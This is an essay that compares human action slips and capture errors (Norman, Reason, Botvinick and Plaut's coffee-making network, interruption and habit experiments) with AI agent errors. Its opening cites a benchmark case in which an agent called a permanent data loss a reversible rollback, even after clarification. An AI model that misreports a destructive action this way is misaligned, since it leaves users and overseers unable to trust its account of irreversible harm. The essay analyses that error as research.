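# Capture errors and habitual action slips as a model of AI agent mistakes

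## Slips, mistakes and how an AI agent acts

A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended. William James described one of the best-known examples in 1890, in which very absent-minded people go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. They normally go to bed after undressing there, and this habit replaces what they meant to do. Psychologists have since sorted slips into kinds, and designers of aircraft, machines and software have built defences against them.

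AI agents make errors that look similar. An agent here is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. *SLBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the exceptions and preconditions in a written procedure. Plans for changing software usually include a rollback, which is a way to return to the earlier state. In one test case that depended on an exception, the agent described a permanent loss of data as a reversible rollback. It did so again after the testers clarified the procedure.

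In both stories, a familiar action replaces the one the situation required. It is harder to tell whether the two errors share a cause. The answer matters in practice because if agents go wrong for reasons like ours, some of the defences that work for people should work for agents too.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason became interested in errors in the early 1970s, after he spooned cat food into his teapot. He was making tea when the cat howled for its dinner, and he mixed up the two routines. Darby (2014) retells the story in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's books. Reason's working definition of an error is a planned sequence of mental or physical activity that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. For example, a pedestrian who fails to cross the street because space debris fell on him has not made an error.

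Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, tells the kinds of error apart with a short series of questions:

1. Did the person intend to act at all? If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person has made a slip or a lapse. In a slip the person does something other than what they intended. In a lapse they forget an intended step.
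3. Did the plan achieve the goal? If the actions went as planned and the goal still slipped away, the error is a mistake, and the fault lies in the plan.

In Reason's medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake, because the doctor chose the wrong ready-made rule. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

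Reason's formal definition from 1990, quoted in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, counts a failure of execution as a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was good. In the clear cases, though, the intention is sound and only the action goes wrong.

Some rule-based mistakes look like slips from the outside. Reason gives the example of a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to recognise meningitis. The doctor applied a normally good rule as intended, but it was wrong for this child. James's diner also did the usual thing in an unusual case, but meant to do something else. We can usually tell a slip from a mistake by asking the person what they intended. The agent in the SLBench case could have made either error. It may have registered the exception and then failed to act on it, or it may never have treated the exception as relevant. A reminder at the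 right moment would help the diner, but the doctor needs a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### Norman's classification

The standard vocabulary for slips comes from *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981). The psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by their presumed source. In his theory, stored units of know-how called schemas direct familiar sequences of action. A schema takes control when it is active enough and fits the situation well enough. Slips can therefore arise in forming the intention, activating the schemas, or triggering them.

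| Where the fault lies | Kind of slip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode error: the action suits a different state of the system | Typing new text into an editor that is waiting for commands |
| | Description error: a loose specification leads to the wrong object | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
| Activation | Capture error: a more frequent or better-learned sequence replaces a similar intended one | Counting photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after a spell of card playing |
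| | Data-driven activation: something in the surroundings sets off an action | Dialling the number of the room in front of you instead of the secretary's telephone number |
| | Associative activation: one idea brings up another linked to it | Saying "Lick Observatory" while picturing the one at Palomar |
| | Loss of activation: the person forgets the intention, or skips, repeats or misorders steps | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
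| Triggering | False triggering: an active schema runs at the wrong moment or blends with another | Answering a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" while counting steps on a run |
| | Failure to trigger: an active schema never runs | Forgetting to stop at the bank on the way to work |

James's diner is the classic capture error. Norman classes capture under activation because the intention was fine but a stronger, similar habit took over. He classes mode and description errors under intention, even though slips are supposed to start from sound intentions. This category excludes bad goals and bad decisions and covers only a narrower fault in how the person specifies the act. Someone who makes a mode error has misread the situation and acts correctly for the one they believe they are in. Someone who puts the lid on the coffee cup has the right goal, but their description of the target,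 "the round thing with an opening this size", fits two objects on the table.

The placement of these errors suggests that they need different repairs. Better information about the current state or the exact target should help with mode and description errors. It may do little for a capture error, where the person already knew what was different this time but needed that knowledge to override the habit at the right moment.

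Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. Norman lists among his mode errors a man who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it, but he says capture could also explain it. He thinks most slips have several causes. Classifying a slip therefore doesn't establish what caused it, which is a bigger problem for agents because we understand their inner workings less well.

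### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request.
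2. The model takes in the prompt and generates an output. This is either a message to the user or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

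Some tool calls only read information, while others, called mutating actions, change the outside world, for example by editing or deleting a file. The loop runs both the same way, so a wrong choice at step 2 can do damage before anyone sees a message.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which keep adding text to the history. That text has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account when it chooses its next output. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and any detail left out can no longer affect what happens next. Until then, the model receives the whole history at every step, including the original instruction. It is as if James's diner had had a note saying "dress for dinner" in front of him at each button. Simple forgetting is therefore a poor explanation when the agent departs from an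 instruction that is still in the window.

An AI agent's next action depends on both its training and its context. Training adjusts the model's parameters over a great many examples, which makes some outputs much more likely than others in any given context. These parameters stay fixed during an ordinary run, so everything specific to the task has to come from the context: the request, the contents of the files and the results of earlier steps. The context also indicates how much weight each instruction should carry, with system and developer instructions ranking above the user's.

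Both training and the current run can therefore favour a usual procedure. It may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, and the agent may have already followed it five times in this run. The exception may be supported by only one sentence, far back in the prompt. This makes something like capture plausible in agents, but doesn't show that it happens.

Something like a mode error can also occur in the loop. If the current folder changes during a Codex session, the harness adds a message with the new location without removing the old one. The prompt then contains both locations, and the model must use the later one to act correctly.

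Agents may make a different mix of errors from people. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compared the two on 25 games whose rules and goals players had to work out for themselves. The people thought aloud as they played, and the agents left written records, so the researchers could often compare an action with the intention behind it. In 144 successful human runs, they confirmed 136 inputs that differed from what the player meant to do, such as a click just outside a button. In 119 successful agent runs, they confirmed seven. Wrong beliefs about the rules were more common among the agents, with 593 compared with 15 among the people.

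This reversal is striking, but I would not read too much into it, because the count depends on what the players happened to reveal. Liu and colleagues point out that agents write down their beliefs as explicit claims, which makes the wrong ones easier to find. Agents also have no hands, so they can't physically miss a button. And unfamiliar games are a poor place to look for capture errors, since players have few established routines to fall into.

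### What a model of agent mistakes must predict

The human categories can serve as a model of agent mistakes only if we can use them to predict which wrong action an agent will take, when it will take it, and what will prevent it. This is much harder than naming failures after they happen.

The human theory does make predictions of this sort. On which action to expect, Reason proposes that when attention, memory or information falls short, people default to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. On timing, he lists four situations in which habits are likely to intrude:

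- a new goal requires a departure from a routine;
- changed conditions require a modification of the routine;
- someone enters a familiar place without a clear purpose;
- the surroundings resemble other, very familiar ones.

In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. Anyone who knew the driver's usual bus and route could have said beforehand what error he was likely to make and where.

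Finding the cause of a slip can show how to prevent it. During World War II, pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the two switches were identical and sat side by side, so he put a small rubber wheel on one and a wedge shape on the other. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) credits his work and the cockpit studies that followed with making such errors virtually disappear.

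Most classifications of agent failure start from failures that have already happened. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges over sixty named categories from 27 papers into six clusters. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into ten modes under reasoning, control flow and action. Its "Action Mismatch" mode, where the agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, comes closest to a slip. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows four headings from research on human error (observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution) and defines errors as observable flaws in behaviour. This definition avoids the need to guess what the agent intended, but it also means that missing error handling in the agent's code counts as a failure of execution, whether the agent planned to write it or never thought of it.

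These schemes are useful for diagnosis. *Beyond the Leaderboard* takes the agreement between separate research teams as evidence that its clusters are valid. That agreement is some evidence that the patterns are real, but it doesn't let us predict what the next agent will do. Observers also don't always agree. *Error* (2013), a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a study in which two observers watched the same air traffic controller in a simulator and noted largely different errors.

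*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failures that researchers observe, the labels they attach, the underlying failure modes that the labels approximate, and the interventions that engineers can apply. "Capture error" written beside a line in an agent's log is only a label. *Human factors and folk models* criticises explanations in human factors research that replace one label with another and that no evidence could refute. An explanation based on capture would be circular if we said that an agent ignored an exception because of capture, and our only evidence for capture was that it ignored the exception.

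Researchers could test the capture explanation by measuring habit strength separately from the errors. They could record how reliably a model takes the usual step when no exception applies, then predict that it will fail most often on exceptions to its strongest habits. If it fails no more often on those than on exceptions to weak habits, that would be evidence against the capture explanation.

Some practical evidence suggests that classifying errors by cause works better than other schemes. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system. Wu first grouped them by where they occurred, but dropped that scheme because the same fault kept turning up in unrelated places, so the groups did not help to predict errors or defend against them. Grouping by mechanism allowed one defence to cover many places. An audit of 15 of the incidents found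 that the system's automated rule checks had prevented none of them in advance, but afterwards blocked 87 per cent of regressions.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, since Wu collected only incidents that had already got past the checks. Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection because observers are selective in what they record, which is a related problem. A fair test on agents needs predictions set in advance and a count of both successful and failed runs.

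## How a habit takes over an intended action

A driver who takes the same road home every evening usually stops at a shop when they mean to, but sometimes drives straight past. The habit is present either way, so it isn't enough to predict a capture error. Psychologists have tried to explain the difference with a verbal theory, a hand-built computer simulation and a neural network that learned from examples. In all three, the habit takes over when support for the intended action is too weak at the moment of choice. The explanations differ on what an intention is, which matters for whether a language model could make the same kind of error.

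### Norman's activation-trigger-schema system

In Norman's theory each schema covers only a narrow range of action, so even a simple errand needs many of them. The schema at the top is the parent, and Norman equates it with the intention itself, such as driving home. Below it are child schemas for following the route, keeping up speed, braking and avoiding obstacles, and a child can have children of its own. An action then unfolds like this:

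1. The person forms an intention, which activates the parent schema.
2. The parent activates its child schemas. Many become ready at once, even if the driver won't need some of them for another ten minutes.
3. Each child schema has trigger conditions, which describe the circumstances in which it should run. An earlier action can satisfy them, and so can something the person sees.
4. A schema that is active enough runs when the situation meets its conditions.

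Many schemas are active at the same time, so activation alone could not put the steps in order. The trigger conditions determine when each schema runs. Norman also assumes that in a skilled activity people need to specify only the top level, and that the rest mostly runs by itself except at critical choice points. This is why people can hold a conversation while driving.

A schema can run without an exact match to the situation. Norman assumes that the more active a schema is, the rougher the match can be. He needed some assumption like this to explain many of the slips he had collected. In one of Reason's cases, someone walking through the back porch to get the car out stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. The porch matched only part of the usual situation for gardening, but that was enough to start the routine.

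Norman's main example is a trip to the fish shop. The route is almost the same as his route home, so he treats it as the route home with one deviation. He has to set up a new schema for the deviation, which must run at a particular junction. If that schema isn't active enough when he gets there, he misses the turn, continues on his usual route, and arrives home without any fish.

Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Norman gives no formula, but suppose that control at the junction goes to the schema with the highest sum of activation and match:

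| Schema | Activation | Match | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home turn | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Shop turn, driver attentive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Shop turn, driver distracted | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The attentive driver reaches the shop, but the distracted one goes home because distraction has weakened the exception while the habit is as strong as before. The junction looks the same on both trips, so seeing it doesn't help the driver choose the right turn. If roadworks cut the match for the home turn to 0.7, its sum would fall to 1.4 and even the distracted driver would reach the shop.

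The stronger the habit, the less distraction it takes to cause the slip. With the home turn at 0.7, the shop turn loses once its activation drops below 0.7. If years of commuting had raised the home turn to 0.85, a much smaller lapse of attention would be enough. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior," and quotes Reason's view that a routine is more likely to intrude the more often and the more recently it has run.

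People sometimes catch a slip just as it begins. Norman infers from this that a monitoring mechanism must exist, separate from the one that selects and carries out the action. The monitor has to compare the action with the intention, which is difficult because the two are specified at different levels. An intention to buy fish doesn't specify which way to turn the steering wheel, so a driver who drives home out of habit may notice nothing wrong until the house comes into view.

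Norman describes this as a preliminary, high-level theory. It does not specify how quickly activation fades, how strongly schemas compete or how close a match has to be, so anyone can choose numbers afterwards to fit a given slip, as in the table.

### Contention scheduling and supervisory attention

Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice developed the theory further in the 1980s by proposing two systems. The first, contention scheduling, settles the competition between schemas in routine activity. Schemas inhibit one another more strongly the more they need the same parts of the body. The second, the supervisory system, provides deliberate attention when a situation is new or dangerous, or requires a departure from routine. It affects behaviour only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas.

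Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, compare the habit system to a horse and the goal system to its rider. The horse walks, avoids obstacles and can find its own way home along a familiar route. The rider doesn't know which leg should move next, but can pull the reins at a junction. On the trip to the fish shop, the rider has to pull the reins at the junction, and if the rider is busy at that moment, the horse goes home.

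In this theory, contention scheduling always selects the action, though the supervisory system sometimes influences the selection. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with an influential mathematical account by Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which a planning system and a habit system each propose an action and whichever system is likely to be more accurate takes control. They argue that such an account does not easily explain how attention can override a well-learned sequence.

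The neuropsychologist Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues, who studied patients with disorganised everyday behaviour, also objected to the proposal. To them, it seemed unprincipled to blame slips on the supervisory system, because slips happen in routine activities, which contention scheduling is supposed to handle by itself. They suggested that control from higher to lower levels could weaken within the routine system, and that this system needed to represent goals.

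### Cooper and Shallice's simulation of coffee making

For years the theory existed only in words, so nobody could check whether it would produce organised behaviour. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned it into a program that makes instant coffee from a simulated hospital breakfast tray. The tray holds 13 objects, including some not needed for coffee, such as a salt packet and a glass of juice. The program has 22 schemas. In line with the objection from Schwartz and her colleagues, each schema serves an explicit goal, and different schemas can serve the same goal, such as adding sugar from a packet or a bowl.

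Every schema has an activation between 0 and 1, which changes on each cycle of the program under five influences:

- excitation from a parent schema that the program has already selected;
- the surroundings, including the objects that the schema could use;
- the schema's own activation, which normally helps to keep it active;
- inhibition from rival schemas that serve the same goal or share a subgoal;
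- a little random noise, which breaks ties.

When a schema's activation passes 0.6, the program selects it. A selected high-level schema excites the schemas below it, and a selected schema at the lowest level produces an action such as picking up or pouring. The program marks each subgoal as achieved, then inhibits the finished schema so that it can select the next one.

In a typical run, the program completed the task with 12 actions in 397 cycles. It picked up the coffee packet, tore it open, emptied it into the mug and put it down. It then spooned in sugar from the bowl and poured milk from the carton. The state of the tray determined much of the order of these actions. For example, once the program had selected the schema for adding sugar from the bowl, the only physically possible next step was to pick up a spoon.

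Cooper and Shallice could then produce slips by changing the balance between the influences. When they gave too much weight to the surroundings, objects triggered low-level actions that served no purpose. More elaborate capture errors occurred only when top-down control remained intact but the competition between schemas went wrong. In one run, the schemas' own activation had too much weight, and the program drank from the sugar bowl before it had made the coffee. With other settings, it left the milk out, added sugar three times or emptied the cereal bowl into the mug.

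Cooper and Shallice also varied the weight of control from above relative to that of the surroundings, running the program 50 times at each of 101 settings from 0 to 1. It worked without errors only between about 0.75 and 0.95. Below 0.35 it mostly picked things up and put them down. This supports the idea that weak control from above disorganises behaviour, though they tested the program mainly against records of neurological patients, not ordinary slips. The match was also incomplete, because the patient whose coffee making they had modelled often used the wrong object, such as oatmeal or butter, while the program hardly ever did in this experiment.

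Someone diagnosing errors from a log can mistake a single fault for several. At settings between 0.65 and 0.75, the scoring scheme recorded a missing subtask and several actions in the wrong sequence. All of these errors occurred because the program had picked up the wrong object, such as the sugar packet instead of the milk carton, and used it for the rest of that subtask. Cooper and Shallice could tell only because they had access to the program's internal state.

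The simulation shows that the theory can work and how one schema can displace another, but it doesn't test the central claim about habits, that the more frequently used schema tends to win. Norman and Shallice suggested that a schema's threshold might fall as a person practises it. In the program, every schema has the same threshold and resting level, and Cooper and Shallice built the whole hierarchy by hand. Nothing in the program represents how often the simulated person has made coffee.

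### A network with no schemas

In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Botvinick and Plaut offered an alternative to explicit schemas, a model that learns its routines. They illustrate the trouble with schemas through a waiter who serves coffee to three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one spoonful and one who takes two. A single schema for adding sugar can't vary with the customer, and having three separate schemas doesn't account for how similar the routines are. They proposed that the waiter has no such schemas, and that his behaviour only looks as if schemas were directing it.

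Their model is a recurrent neural network, which means that its internal state at one step feeds into the next. At each step it receives a description of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, for example a cup of clear liquid and a torn packet. It has 19 possible outputs. Some change the world, such as "pour", and others move its gaze, such as "look at the spoon". Between input and output are 50 hidden units. Each unit adds up the activations of the units that feed into it, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

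aⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ))

Here aⱼ is the activation of the receiving unit, aᵢ is the activation of each unit feeding into it, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The hidden units also receive their own values from the previous step, which are the network's only record of what it has done so far.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of coffee making and two of tea making. The coffee versions differed in whether sugar or cream came first and in whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. They also trained it on 267 single-step examples of actions that were plausible with the objects in view. At every step, the training program compared the network's next action with the correct one and used the difference to make small changes to the network's connections. Training took 20,000 passes through the examples. In half of the coffee and tea sequences,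 an instruction to make coffee or tea was present during the first step only.

In testing, each action changed the simulated worktop and so determined the next input. The network made no errors in 300 runs. In a separate simulation, it also learned all three of the waiter's recipes. The hidden units followed a similar path each time sugar went into a drink, but the path shifted slightly depending on whether the drink was tea or coffee and what had already been added, and these shifts served the same function as the parent schema.

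Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding random noise to the network's hidden units after every step. With a little noise, most errors looked like human slips. They occurred mainly at the transitions between subtasks, and the network usually carried out a complete, familiar subtask at the wrong moment. For example, it added sugar twice, or skipped the sugar and went on to the cream. Its most common error when making tea was to add cream, which belonged only to the coffee routine.

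These errors arise because the network responds to a distorted internal state as it would to the most similar state it has learned. At the end of adding sugar, the states for tea and coffee are close together but require different actions. In the middle of a subtask, states that require different actions are usually further apart, so it takes more noise to cause a visible error. Botvinick and Plaut conclude that choice points differ from other steps only in degree, depending on how distinct the contexts of the competing actions are.

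The fault can begin well before the error. In runs where the network added sugar a second time, its internal state had usually begun to resemble the state for "no sugar yet" several steps earlier, while it was adding cream. This didn't affect its actions until it finished adding cream and had to select the next subtask. Noise in the middle of a subtask caused many more errors at the next transition than the same noise near the end. Botvinick and Plaut predicted that interruptions would affect people in the same way, and a later experiment with people making coffee supported this prediction.

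To test whether the more frequent routine tends to take over, they retrained the network with different proportions of tea and coffee. They then instructed it to make tea, added the same amount of noise each time, and counted how often it put in cream over 500 runs.

| Training examples | Odds of adding cream to tea |
|---|---|
| Five times as much tea as coffee | 0.02 |
| Equal amounts | 0.07 |
| Five times as much coffee as tea | 0.15 |

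The odds were about seven times as high when coffee was the more common drink as when tea was. Botvinick and Plaut found similar results when they kept the amount of tea training constant and varied only the coffee training, so the difference was not simply due to less practice with tea. They also traced the cause by gradually shifting the network's internal state from the tea pattern towards the coffee pattern. When coffee dominated the training, a smaller shift was enough to produce the wrong action. As in the fish-shop example, a stronger habit needs less distraction to take over, but here the relationship results from learning, not from numbers someone chose.

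Heavier noise disrupted the subtasks themselves, and the network made errors like those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, a disorder of everyday action that follows brain damage. It left out more steps as the noise increased, and it fell back on picking things up, putting them down and looking around, the actions that had suited the widest range of situations in training. Cooper and Shallice had to disturb their program in several ways to get different kinds of error, while a single disturbance produced them all in the network. That makes the network the simpler explanation, though adding noise to 50 numbers is a very loose model of both lapses of attention and brain damage.

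### The dispute over goals

Botvinick and Plaut's network contains nothing that represents a goal, which they argued in 2004 was an advantage. They pointed out that goals depend on context. For example, someone who cleans the house before their mother visits has a different goal from someone who is just tidying up. For some routines, such as going for a walk or playing the violin, it is hard to name a definite goal. The network could still behave as if it had goals, for instance by sipping until the cup was empty.

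Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, rejected this view, which they took to imply that schemas and goals are by-products of behaviour and cause nothing. They compared the two models using further arguments and simulations, and concluded that only explicit schemas and goals could account for how flexibly people act.

The case for goals is strongest where people adapt a routine to the state of the world. Someone who takes two sugars doesn't put the spoon down between spoonfuls, and someone who finds the packet already open doesn't try to open it. A person who represents the goal of having sugar in the cup can work out which steps remain. In the waiter simulation, the network did add two spoonfuls without putting the spoon down, but Botvinick and Plaut had trained it on exactly that sequence. It also treated the sugar packet and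 the bowl as interchangeable, but they had trained it directly on both.

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one implementation for matters of theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks in general can do. They have a point, because a network with 50 hidden units that learned six sequences is weak evidence about the limits of networks that learn from far more varied experience. But even if a better network could work without explicit goals, people might still rely on them.

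The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cooper and colleagues note that, in the same reply, Botvinick and Plaut accepted that a habit system and a goal-directed system interact to control action. The two sides still disagreed about whether the habit system needs goals of its own. In 2004, Botvinick and Plaut had already granted that people sometimes use explicit goals and that planning or correcting errors would probably require additions to the network.

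The Goal Circuit model, which Cooper and colleagues published in 2013, combines the two approaches. It adds the current goals to the inputs of Botvinick and Plaut's network and has the network predict the next goals along with the next action. An executive system guides the network early in training and helps less as the network practises. Cooper and colleagues report that the model reproduces important parts of the original network's behaviour, withstands noise and can be directed through its goals. These results suggest that explicit goals are useful, particularly for directing a routine from outside, but they don't show that routine action requires them.

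The two original models are similar in how they explain what goes wrong in a capture error and when, but they differ on whether the intention survives. In Cooper and Shallice's program, an observer could in principle find that a high-level schema was still selected while a rival took over the action, which would be a slip in the strict sense. When Botvinick and Plaut's network puts cream in tea, its internal state has moved towards the one for coffee, and nothing else in the network records that the drink was supposed to be tea. "It forgot the instruction" and "the coffee habit took over" then describe the same event, so a lapse can't be distinguished from a slip.

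### From the network to other learned models

The coffee network and a language model both learn from example sequences by producing the next item, and in both, errors lead to small adjustments of the connections. The network shows that a system that has learned only to continue sequences can fall into the more frequent of two similar routines, even with no stored habit separate from its general knowledge of the tasks. This answers one objection to looking for capture in AI agents, which is that a machine without human habits, distractions or intentions couldn't make such an error.

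If other learned models behave like Botvinick and Plaut's model of making tea and coffee, their errors should cluster where two tasks diverge after a shared series of steps, and more of those errors should be switches to the task that was more common in training. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different mixtures of two procedures, as Botvinick and Plaut did, and counting how often each copy switches from one procedure to the other by mistake. For a finished language model, they would have to estimate the mixture, since they can't easily change its training data.

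However, the network differs greatly from a language model. It made no errors until the researchers added noise, so it can't explain why a language model would make them without noise. After the first step, the network held its instruction only in hidden values that changed at every step, whereas a language model usually still has the instruction in its context window. An agent is more like the network once its harness has shortened the history. A robot that has learned to turn what its camera sees into its next movement is also more like the network in some respects.

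If a language model ignores an exception that is still in its context window, the error may be more like Norman's example of the driver who misses the turn for the fish shop than like the drifting memory in Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network. The driver's plan can still exist but not be active enough at the junction. The coffee-making network can't show whether the same thing happens in a language model.

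Botvinick and Plaut were cautious about generalizing from one domain to another. Researchers had already used similar networks to model how people understand and produce sentences, including their speech errors, and Botvinick and Plaut suspected that language and action rest on common principles. But they added that these principles could work very differently in the two domains, because such networks adapt to the detailed structure of whatever they learn.

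## What diaries and experiments show about human slips

Much of what psychologists know about slips comes from diaries in which people recorded their own. These diaries suggest when habits intrude but not how often, so later researchers tried to produce slips in the laboratory. They found it fairly easy to make people lose their place in a routine, but much harder to give them a new habit strong enough to override their intentions.

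### The collections

Norman's rule was to analyse a slip only if the person who made it, or someone watching, had recorded it immediately. He also tried to find out what the person had been thinking. For example, someone arranging to see students typed "can we eat" instead of "can we meet" while thinking about a lunch appointment. Without that detail, the error would look like a simple typing mistake. However, Norman took most of his roughly 1,000 incidents from Reason's publications, studies of pilot error and official accident reports, and some of these did not meet his rule.

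Reason used diaries to collect slips over long periods. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", his term for what Norman calls capture errors. The activity that intrudes usually shares places, movements or objects with the intended one. Reason does not say how many diarists or slips the 40 per cent is based on, so it is best to treat the figure as rough.

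According to Reason, these slips happen mostly during largely automatic tasks in familiar places that rarely change, such as kitchens, bathrooms and offices. Usually a worry or distraction has taken the person's attention at a point where the routine could go more than one way. Too much attention can also cause errors. Someone who stops mid-routine to check how far they have got may misjudge it, and then repeat or skip a step.

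### What the diaries leave out

Diaries of slips record errors but not the actions that went right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone performs 500 routine actions and 20 unfamiliar ones a day, and gets 1 per cent of each wrong. They will make five errors a day in routine actions and one every five days in unfamiliar ones. Their diary will make routine actions look more error-prone, although the risk is the same for both. Reason's finding that slips cluster in kitchens and bathrooms is open to this objection, because people perform many routine actions there.

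Diaries also omit slips that nobody noticed and many that people noticed but didn't record. A person who forgets both an action and the intention behind it has little reason to suspect that anything went wrong. Norman had seen people turn the starter of a car whose engine was already running, and had done it himself, but his collection contained no such case. Most of the mode errors he collected involved computers, which may reflect where he and his colleagues worked more than the nature of mode errors in general.

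Norman admits that many slips fit several categories, so even a complete record would not settle how common each kind is. Reason says that omissions are the most frequent type of error, and also that two-fifths of slips are habit intrusions. Both can be true, because a driver who goes home without stopping for fish has both omitted a turn and followed a habit.

Norman thought that reliable estimates of how often slips occur would require long video recordings of people's behaviour. A colleague, Donald MacKay, argued that ordinary collections of slips could still give reasonable estimates if the omissions were random. Random omission seems unlikely for capture errors, since people are more likely to remember getting into bed before dinner than opening the wrong drawer.

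Researchers can count an agent's chances to make a given error more easily than a person's, because a complete log contains every tool call, including the correct ones. They are much less certain what the agent intended, which a human diarist can usually report.

### Interrupting a routine

Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, asked 22 students to make 50 cups of instant coffee in about an hour. The students added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they had to vary, stirring in each ingredient before adding the next. On 80 per cent of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" and held up a subtraction problem, which the student solved before continuing. Half of these interruptions came just after the student had poured in the cream or sugar, and half after the stirring, when the student had to choose the next step.

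Norman and Reason both held that people make a mental check at such choice points, which suggests that an interruption at the end of a subtask should do the most harm. Botvinick and Plaut's neural network predicted that an interruption in the middle would be worse. The students' errors matched the network's prediction:

| Interruption | Cups made | Cups with a wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0 |
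| In the middle of a subtask | 492 | 19 |
| At the end of a subtask | 471 | 4 |

In five of the 23 errors, the student began to reach for the wrong thing and then corrected the movement. Seven students made all 23 errors, and each of them had a higher error rate after interruptions in the middle. This is good evidence that the timing of a distraction matters, although it comes from few errors in a single task.

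This experiment is weaker evidence about capture errors. The students added sugar or cream twice, or left out the sugar, because they had lost track of what was already in the cup. No stronger routine had replaced the one they intended, so most of these errors were closer to lapses. The students made 17 of the errors in the first half of the session and six in the second, so practice seemed to help.

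People had made only 23 errors while making more than 1,200 cups of coffee. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) therefore used a task designed to lead to more errors. It has seven steps, whose initials spell UNRAVEL, and at each step people answer a different question about a letter and a digit on a screen. At U, for example, they decide whether a character is underlined or in italics, and at R whether it is red or yellow. After L, they start again at U. Each answer has its own key, so the researchers could tell from a keypress which step the person thought they had reached.

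About once every six steps, a box appeared and the person had to type a few characters into it before continuing. The experiments involved 300 students:

| Length of interruption | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

After an interruption, people chose the wrong step more often, but when they chose the right one they answered as accurately as before. This suggests that they had lost their place rather than become less attentive to everything. The shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step, so elapsed time alone is also a poor explanation.

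Interruptions don't always cause errors. Couffe (2017) notes that they seem to affect accuracy less than measures of time. Altmann and colleagues suggest that in many earlier studies the screen showed people enough to work out where they had been, so they resumed slowly but correctly. An agent whose full history is still in the context window has a similar record to work from.

### Training people to form a habit

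A capture error requires a strong habit that competes with a different intention, and neither interruption experiment included such a habit. Many researchers have studied this competition by adapting a test first used on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea, and returns the rat to the lever. After moderate training the rat presses less, but after long training it may press as much as before, even though it no longer wants the food. Psychologists take this persistence as the mark of a habit.

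In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. After three days, they tended to keep pressing. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), De Wit, Kindt and colleagues knew of no other experiment that had strengthened human habits through longer training. They reported five failed attempts of their own, the last two of which were designed to repeat the 2009 study.

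| People | What they learned to do | Amount of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected the shock to one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins in a game | 32 or 160 trials per picture | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
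| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 1 or 3 days | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 1 or 3 days | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted |

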